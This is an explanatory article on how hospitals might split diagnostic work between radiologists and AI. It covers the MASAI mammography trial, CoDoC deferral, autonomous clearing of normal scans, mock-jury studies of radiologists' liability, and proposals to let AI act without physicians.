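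Some versions of these arrangements would keep the competition going. A summary of the patient's history avoids this because it contains no verdict on the scan, and in the chest X-ray experiment the history was what helped radiologists. But in Rajpurkar's own example of putting AI first, the AI reviews a trauma center's chest X-rays overnight. The radiologist would then see the AI's reading before making her own, as in the first-opinion design. Aidoc is developing a similar product. According to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026), it would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. A radiologist who corrects such a draft could easily anchor on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given the product breakthrough status, which speeds up review but doesn't allow the company to sell it.

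Case allocation comes closest to ending the competition, because either the radiologist or the AI reads most scans alone. In *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), Rajpurkar calls it the most promising of the three approaches. Agarwal and colleagues had reached a similar division by comparing costs. The radiologist would still have to reconcile two opinions on the shared cases, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

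The editorial doesn't test its proposal. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilot programs that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also want new bodies to certify AI for clinical use, since the FDA doesn't normally assess how a product fits into a department's work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Rajpurkar co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use these systems.

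Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, draws a different lesson from the same experiments. He told Orenstein that when AI alone beats AI plus experts, clinicians need training in how to use AI. No experiment described so far has shown that training closes the gap. Langlotz agrees, though, that AI might work best without oversight in some screening programs, where the scans are almost certainly normal. Rajpurkar concedes that most of the evidence on radiologists' biases comes from narrow tools and that the findings might differ for broader systems.

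### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a cautious form of allocation on real patients. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either this double reading or reading supported by an AI system called Transpara.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score, and for scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked the suspicious areas on the image.

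The results appeared in stages. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what radiologists found and how much they had to read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

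| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The number of women called back who did not have cancer was nearly the same in both groups, at 772 with AI and 765 without it.

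The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was much worse, and had decided beforehand that a rate up to 20% higher would be acceptable. The upper limit of 18% is just within that margin.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the proportion of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Two randomly chosen groups of about the same size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more. Chance may explain part of the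 difference, but the rest must be cancers that would not have come to light within two years without the AI.

For some of those women, an earlier diagnosis will have made treatment easier or more effective. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their tumors would never have troubled them and treatment could only do harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Early detection should produce this pattern, though harmless tumors would often look the same. Of the 23 extra cancers still confined to the place where they began, about half were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. The next round of screening should help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because if the AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

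A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so MASAI provides no direct evidence about letting AI read alone. The trial also changed both how many radiologists read a scan and what they saw when they read it. The triage reduced the workload. The extra cancers probably came more from the scores and marks, because removing a second reader shouldn't by itself help anyone find more. Confirming this and measuring how much each change contributed would have required a third group, in which the AI decided how many radiologists read each scan but they couldn't see its scores and marks.

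MASAI is also imperfect evidence for role separation, because the radiologists saw the AI's opinion of every scan they read. Rajpurkar and Topol consider this kind of assistance disappointing, yet these radiologists did better than pairs of radiologists working without it. Perhaps the AI was wrong too rarely for its mistakes to do the damage that wrong suggestions did in Dratsch's experiment. The trial had no AI-alone condition, so nobody knows whether the radiologists did better than Transpara would have by itself.

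### Learning from past cases who should read

The Swedish researchers fixed their cutoff in advance, whereas CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, works out its cutoffs from past cases. Computer scientists call this learned deferral. "Deferral" means that the software hands a case to a clinician, the reverse of the deference in earlier sections.

CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI without altering it. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. From these facts, and without the scan itself, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score.

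A hypothetical hospital might have 1,000 past cases that fall into three bands.

| AI's score | Cases | AI right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 693 | 672 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 130 | 164 | Clinician |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 92 | 85 | AI |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 921 | |

If each band goes to the better judge, the total is 693 + 164 + 92 = 949, which is higher than the total for either the AI or the clinician alone, and she reads only 200 scans. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician had to see both answers and pick the right one. Here the score determines who reads each scan, so nobody has to choose between two answers.

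Counting right answers treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. In the lowest band, the AI calls every patient healthy, so its 7 errors are all missed cases. If the clinician's 28 errors in that band were 3 missed cases and 25 false alarms, her reading would catch 4 patients whom the AI misses and add 25 false alarms. She should then read this band too if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, even though she makes four times as many errors.

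CoDoC handles this with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much sensitivity counts compared with specificity. The benefit of sending a case with score z to the clinician can then be written as

D(z) = λ p₁(z) [c₁(z) − a(z)] + (1 − λ) p₀(z) [c₀(z) − (1 − a(z))]

Here p₁(z) and p₀(z) are how common the score is among patients with and without the disease, and c₁(z) and c₀(z) are how often the clinician is right about each group at that score. a(z) is 1 if the AI would call the patient ill and 0 if it wouldn't. The clinician should get the case whenever D(z) is above zero. When the score is low, a(z) is 0 and the formula weighs the patients she would catch against the false alarms she would raise, as in the example.

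A hospital may have only a few dozen past patients with the disease, so several cutoffs can fit its records equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, basing the estimate for each score partly on cases with similar scores.

### What CoDoC achieved on old scans

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested the system on records of past patients. The largest breast-screening test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each mammogram and may call in a third. In the setup described below, any scan that CoDoC didn't leave to the AI went through this usual process.

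| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (double reading) | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The number of readings by radiologists fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, although the specificities in its table imply a drop of only about 20%. Either way, dividing the work did better than the radiologists or the AI alone. This is complementarity, and it occurred without any radiologist seeing the AI's opinion.

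The results for tuberculosis were less encouraging. At three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a genetic test of their sputum. Dvijotham and colleagues asked whether five commercial AI systems could decide from the X-ray who needed the genetic test, and whether CoDoC could improve on them by sending some X-rays to a radiologist. CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but did not improve the two most accurate.

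To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it use up to ten separate bands of scores and training it on the same cases they tested it on. The results still barely improved. One argument for role separation, made in the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, is that people and AI can compensate for each other because their errors only partly overlap. The CoDoC result shows a limit of this argument. The radiologists in Dhaka may well have been right about some X-rays that the best systems got wrong, but a department can benefit from this only if it can identify those X-rays in advance, and it couldn't do so from the AI's score.

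All of these results come from simulations. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical", and no patient's scan went to an AI or a radiologist because of it. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the deferred scans exactly as they did when they read every scan.

### What can go wrong

A division of labor based on past patients can fail when the patients change. Suppose the hospital in the example begins to screen older people, and the number of correct answers the AI gives in the lowest band falls from 693 to 665. If nothing else changes, the total drops to 921, the same number the clinician would have gotten right alone. The 28 additional errors are all missed diseases, and they occur in the band that no clinician reads.

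Dvijotham and colleagues applied an AI developed on other British and American data to an unfamiliar American screening center, where it became less accurate. CoDoC did better than both the AI and the local radiologists, but only after the researchers retrained it on 8,783 cases from that center. In the English data, the AI raised more false alarms than radiologists among women over 70. CoDoC sent more of these women's scans to a radiologist, even though it had no information about their age. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but radiologists alone did better for this group.

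Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, worry that removing the easy scans would leave radiologists with only subtle and complex cases, making their work more tiring and leading to more errors. Radiologists also need to see many normal scans to keep their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees need them to learn from. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal scans back in, which would give up part of the saving. But removing normal scans could also help radiologists catch abnormalities, since people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare.

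In MASAI, a radiologist reading a mammogram that the AI had scored as low-risk knew the score and knew that nobody else would check her work. She might reasonably have looked at it less carefully. The overall results show that any such effect didn't outweigh the benefits, but they don't rule it out.

How much she should trust a "low-risk" label depends on who is being scanned. Nina Kottler of the radiology company Radiology Partners told Orenstein that AI is more reliable at ruling out disease where disease is rare. Suppose an AI misses 5% of abnormal scans and correctly clears 60% of normal ones. Among 10,000 screening mammograms with 60 cancers, it would clear 5,964 healthy women and 3 with cancer, so about one label in 2,000 would be wrong. Among 10,000 hospital X-rays with 3,000 abnormalities, it would clear 4,200 normal X-rays and 150 abnormal ones, so about one label in 29 would be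 wrong.

The first figure sounds impressive mainly because breast cancer is rare. Someone who cleared the same mammograms by tossing a coin would be wrong about only one in every 167 they cleared. So a company's claim that its "normal" label is right 99.9% of the time means little unless the company also reports what share of cancers the label misses.

### Clearing normal mammograms without a radiologist

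In early September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that it had received a European CE mark for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, explains that at least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. The certificate covers only organized screening, so it doesn't apply to a woman who has found a lump.

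The main study behind Vara's software covered more than 460,000 women in Germany and found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI support than without. Vara paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive, and it wasn't randomized. It is good evidence that the software can help radiologists. But because radiologists were still doing double reading, it is only indirect evidence about what happens to women whose mammograms no radiologist sees.

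The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Although Vara's software reports scans alone, the company meets this requirement by having people oversee the system instead of each case. A second program, ATMON, tracks changes in the mammography equipment and in how often each site finds cancers and calls women back. If these figures move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading all of the site's scans. Vara compares this to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they need to take over.

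An autopilot's mistakes usually show up faster than a screening AI's. A site that screens 1,000 women a month might expect to find about six cancers a month, but chance alone will often make that four or eight. It could therefore take many months to notice that the AI had begun to miss one cancer in six. Missed cancers may not appear for a year or two. Re-reading a random sample of cleared mammograms, as Nash and colleagues propose for chest X-rays, would also be slow, because with the AI in the example above, radiologists would have to re-read about 2,000 to find a single missed cancer. Changes in equipment and in the AI's scores are easier to detect, and tracking them may be the most useful part of the monitoring.

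Vara doesn't expect screening programs to adopt the new mode immediately, and some guidelines don't yet permit it. Each country's program decides how many radiologists must read a scan, even when the software has a CE mark.

### Chest X-rays that only an AI has read

Autonomous reading came earlier for chest X-rays, and the company Oxipit already holds a CE mark for software that reports normal ones without a radiologist. There is also more evidence, though it is uneven. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that sorts normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The shares below are calculated from the counts it gives for four of those studies.

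| Setting | X-rays | Cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays that the AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in Denmark | 1,529 | 9% | 10 of 1,100 (1%) |
| A hospital in Singapore | 20,944 | 29% | 299 of 12,711 (2%) |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 72% | 749 of 19,632 (4%) |
| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) |

In these four studies, the AI missed a larger share of the abnormal X-rays when it cleared a larger share of all X-rays. The Indian system would have spared radiologists nearly all of their reading but missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. The Danish system missed very few abnormal X-rays but would have reduced the reading by less than a tenth. The patients also differed greatly between these settings, so the choice of threshold explains only part of the difference in results.

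Vasilev and colleagues give special weight to their own earlier Russian study, the only large one under real-world conditions. The AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays, and 290 of the cleared ones, about one in 1,100, were abnormal. In their review, Vasilev and colleagues report 99.9% sensitivity and 100% specificity for this system, but those figures are hard to believe. They imply that all 260,058 X-rays the AI didn't clear were abnormal. That would be 45% of the people screened, while the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays is between 1% and 20%, according to the same review. If the true share was in that range, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity between 95% and 99.7%, which is still good, though at the lower end the AI would miss one abnormal X-ray in 20.

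The review concludes that these systems are ready for clinical practice, which looks premature given its other findings. It also reports that thorough real-world trials remain scarce, that 5 of the 11 studies are at high risk of bias, and that only two followed X-rays as they came in.

Researchers don't agree on what a normal chest X-ray is. An old scar or a slightly enlarged heart may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old but worrying in a 30-year-old. Nash and colleagues want the profession to agree on a definition before hospitals use such software, and want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used in training. They also point out that a patient with a normal X-ray may still be ill. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows, and an AI given only the image won't suggest one.

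Hospitals in the United Kingdom currently can't let Oxipit's software report alone, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. Data protection law also lets patients opt out of significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, so hospitals would need a way to send those patients' scans to a radiologist. Many people might opt out. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

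They nevertheless favor changing the rules once the evidence is strong enough, because the shortage of radiologists also harms patients. They report that about 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Before the rules can change, somebody has to decide who is responsible when the software misses a cancer. The instructions for existing products usually make the clinician responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no clinician saw the scan. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and Nash and colleagues expect the courts to settle part of this.

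## Mock juries judging radiologists who disagreed with AI

When a radiologist reads a scan with an AI's help, most legal experts hold her responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. They see the AI as a tool and ask whether she used it properly. If she overrules the AI and misses a disease, the patient can sue her, and in the United States a jury may have to decide whether she was negligent.

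Courts have rarely faced this question. A research group led from Brown University, including Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird, has studied it by asking members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits.

### What the jurors decided

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with permanent brain damage. Another 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, and that patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results.

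| What participants read about the AI | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when she overruled a correct AI flag than when she had no AI, by about 17 points in the first case and 14 in the second. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". With roughly 130 people in each group, both figures have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the penalty is probably real but its size is uncertain. Having an AI that made the same mistake didn't clearly help her.

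Most participants sided with the patient even without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's explanation that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, lay jurors can see it too, and they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. If an AI flagged the abnormality, the patient's lawyer can add that the radiologist was alerted to it at the time.

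The penalty could affect a whole jury more than one juror. If 12 randomly chosen members of the public judged the brain bleed as the participants did, the chance that at least seven would initially side with the patient would be 56% without AI and 92% if AI had correctly flagged the bleed. But unlike the participants, real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and then deliberate. They also learn much more about the case, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) points out.

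### Why error rates lowered the blame

Some participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this reduced the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, which removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In the lung cancer case, the share fell by less than six percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen one disease, or its outcome, as more severe than the other.

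In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that people often think of AI as "magic", and that learning it makes mistakes gives them more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. He and the other researchers also suggest that reminding jurors that the AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of human error. This would explain why telling jurors the AI's error rate also helped a radiologist who had made the same mistake as the AI. Another explanation is that if the AI is wrong about only 1% of the scans it calls normal, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see.

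Jurors also have a good reason to want the false alarm rate. Patients don't sue when a radiologist correctly overrules a false alarm, so in lawsuits over a missed disease that the AI flagged, the AI was always right. Jurors who see only these cases could easily conclude that overruling the AI is reckless. The false alarm rate gives them some idea of how often a flag is wrong.

Still, a rate of 50% is a weak excuse, because it means that half of the flagged patients had a bleed. That should make any radiologist look again carefully. Some participants may have heard "50%" and concluded that the AI was guessing.

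### Reading the scan twice

The same group's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the way a radiologist works affects how much people blame her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment. The researchers gave 282 people the brain bleed case, again with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. She missed the bleed in both versions.

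Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty.

The experiment doesn't show why it helped. Participants may have given her credit for looking twice, or for forming her own opinion before the AI could influence it. Separating these explanations would require a version in which she looked twice but only after seeing the flag.

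In the second-opinion arrangement, radiologists read the image before seeing the AI's result. This made the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study less likely to agree with the AI, so a hospital that adopted it might see more disagreements, even if jurors judged each one less harshly. Radiologists would also need time for two readings, and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, considers it an open question whether they have it.

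### Why another test is the safer choice

Some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag, the patient's lawyer can use that record to show that the radiologist had a warning. In Penn State's article, Baird says that if you disagree with the AI and are wrong, "this will be used against you".

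She can avoid this by ordering another scan. The scan will probably find the disease if the AI was right, and if the AI was wrong, the patient has had an unnecessary test but is unlikely to sue over it. She gets similar protection by adopting the AI's finding in her report. Doctors who order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits are practicing defensive medicine.

In an invented example, an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal. She is right about 98 of them, but the other 2 show bleeds. If she overrules every flag, she spares 98 patients a needless test but misses both bleeds. Testing all 100 patients would find the bleeds, and would be better for the patients overall if a missed bleed is more than 49 times as bad as a needless test.

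That may well be true if the test is a repeat head scan, so a cautious radiologist isn't necessarily practicing bad medicine. It is much less likely if the next step is a lung biopsy, which can cause harm. But the radiologist's interests are similar in both cases, because she could be sued for missing a disease and bears almost none of the burden of the test. Patients bear the discomfort and anxiety, and everyone who pays for health care shares the expense.

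The mock-jury experiments measured only what jurors thought, so they don't show that doctors respond this way. Some evidence suggests that fear of a lawsuit could be a motive. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named this fear as a source of stress. Some evidence also suggests that radiologists yield to the AI's false alarms. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study by Bernstein's group, radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. They wrongly reported an abnormality in 51.4% of the normal cases without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% when the AI falsely reported one. But automation bias could also explain this increase, without any fear of a lawsuit.

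Legal caution might also help explain why the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time. Researchers could measure the effect of this caution by giving radiologists the same AI results and varying whether a patient's lawyer could see them.

### When the doctor followed bad advice

Doctors would feel less pressure to defer to AI if jurors were just as hard on those who followed its mistakes. In 2019 the legal scholar Nicholson Price and two co-authors suggested that jurors might be, at least when the AI recommends something unusual. Malpractice law favors standard care, so a doctor who follows unusual advice takes a legal risk.

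*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. In its scenarios, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a fictional patient with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. The 1,356 American adults in the analysis, surveyed in March 2020, rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

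Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of lay jurors.

| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
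|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics imply 6.07.

The doctor followed advice that turned out to be harmful in the first and third rows, and rejected advice that would have been better in the other two. Americans in 2020 rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when she agreed with the AI, whichever dose she gave, but only 0.68 points higher when she gave the standard dose. So they rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice above one who gave the standard dose against that advice.

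Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the technology became more common, but by 2023 the benefit of agreeing with the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but the effect is about a third as large. The two surveys worded the question differently, so people's attitudes may have changed less than this suggests.

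German physicians rated a doctor's decision to give the unusual dose at 6.07 if the AI had recommended it and 5.31 if it hadn't. For the standard dose, the difference was small and could be due to chance. This would reassure a doctor who wants to follow unusual advice from an AI, but the physicians all came from four university hospitals and may judge colleagues differently than court-appointed experts do.

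Neither experiment included a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether following the AI is safer than not having its advice. In Bernstein's experiment, jurors judged a radiologist who shared the AI's mistake about as favorably as one who made it without AI. Together, the studies suggest that following wrong advice doesn't add much to a doctor's legal risk, while overruling right advice does.

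AI could still reduce the number of lawsuits radiologists lose overall. As Tobia and colleagues point out, legal risk also depends on how often patients come to harm, and a good AI should prevent some mistakes. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 10 bleeds in a year. An AI flags 8 of them, and she accepts 4 of those flags, so she misses 6. If every miss led to a lawsuit and a single juror from Bernstein's experiment decided each one, she would lose an average of 5.6 lawsuits without AI and 3.9 with it. She would be worse off with the AI only if she accepted fewer than 2 of the 8 flags. The example leaves out any bleeds she might newly miss because the AI hadn't flagged them.

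### Who should bear the risk

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors carry too much of the responsibility. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers describes "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". He and his co-authors write that people see doctors as controlling how the technology is used, and so blame them more than the companies that sell it, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. Doctors may have little real control if a hospital requires them to use a system they cannot check.

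Doctors may not be able to avoid the problem by refusing to use AI either. Some legal commentators expect that once certain tools become standard, a doctor could be negligent for not using one that would have prevented her mistake.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that the AMA would instead hold AI manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that required doctors to use the product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

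The shield seems to suit a doctor who follows bad advice much better than one who overrules good advice. When a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the AI hasn't injured anyone, and the mistake is hers. A law that protected her for following the AI but not for overruling it would give her another reason to defer to the AI. The effect would depend on the wording, especially on whether "used as intended" includes disagreeing. The demand for performance data might do more for doctors who overrule the AI, since the false alarm rate removed the penalty in Bernstein's brain bleed case.

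The AMA also wants to change the contracts between vendors and their customers. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a vendor's legal losses.

In a lawsuit that followed a patient's death in Alabama, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its license left the final medical decision to doctors. If other courts accept this argument, a vendor could limit its liability by describing its product as advice, even if the hospital expects doctors to follow it. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible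 for what their systems do. That may be true of AI in general, but there are still few precedents in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that organizations running LLMs have seldom been liable for wrong medical advice, partly because many of these systems tell users to consult a professional.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take responsibility for monitoring how well their systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a system whose workings they can't see. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is asking the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and avoid extra monitoring that doesn't reflect a product's risk. This request concerns regulation and doesn't settle who should compensate an injured patient.

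Radiologists disagree about who would be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% thought the radiologist would be, and another 41% favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

If doctors no longer have to pay damages, patients will need someone else who can. The AMA's insurance requirement is meant to make sure that AI companies are able to pay, but winning a case against a developer may be harder than winning one against a radiologist. Instead of showing jurors the scan and asking an expert what the radiologist should have seen, the patient may have to prove what went wrong inside a model that even the hospital can't inspect.

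## The 2026 proposal to let AI decide without a physician

The mock jurors always had a doctor to judge. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors think that some medical decisions soon shouldn't involve one. They made their case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay that JAMA published in August 2026. The argument has three premises:

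1. Generative AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Once AI alone is consistently better at a task than humans alone, a physician who corrects it adds more errors than she removes.
3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it lose their skills.

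Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that AI alone will probably provide better care on these tasks than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They expect AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

The proposal doesn't cover surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), it also excludes radiology, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. Yet European certification of autonomous AI has gone furthest in radiology, with software from Vara and Oxipit. Those products clear only normal scans, and an AI can be good enough to do that part of the job alone without being better than radiologists at the whole job.

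Three of the four authors have financial ties to the field. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and that his son and co-author Neal Khosla runs Curai. Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with health care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The fourth author, Abe Baker-Butler, is Emanuel's research assistant. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if Prasad is right, this essay depends on how its authors chose and read other people's studies, so those studies need checking.

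### Emergency patients and the o1-preview model

Some of the best evidence for the first premise concerns o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024. A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published six experiments with it in *Science* in April 2026. In one, the model and physicians gave second opinions on 76 real patients from an emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a patient whose records contained a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model correctly suggested that lupus explained the patient's illness.

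At triage, when hospital staff know least about a patient, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 55.3% (42 patients) for physicians. Doctors had already treated all the patients, so the model's diagnoses did not affect their care.

The model's lead was larger on vignettes, at 97% to 74% for diagnosis and 89% to 34% for management decisions. The 74% comes from the unaided physicians in Goh's 2024 trial, so the doubts about that trial's rubric, which rewards complete lists, apply here too.

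The emergency cases are more convincing because they came from ordinary hospital records. But a nurse or doctor had already talked to each patient and written down what seemed important. The model and the physicians giving second opinions had only the text of those records and couldn't look at scans or the patient, so the study didn't compare the model with a doctor at the bedside.

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

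Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) chooses its own questions and tests. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system has an AI model simulate a discussion among a panel of experts. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, revises its hypotheses based on the results and orders more tests if necessary.

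Physicians follow these same four steps. Zhang's team wanted AI to help with the earlier steps so that it would stop competing with clinicians over the last one. MAI-DxO does the earlier steps and also makes the diagnosis, so using AI in the earlier steps doesn't by itself leave the decision to the clinician.

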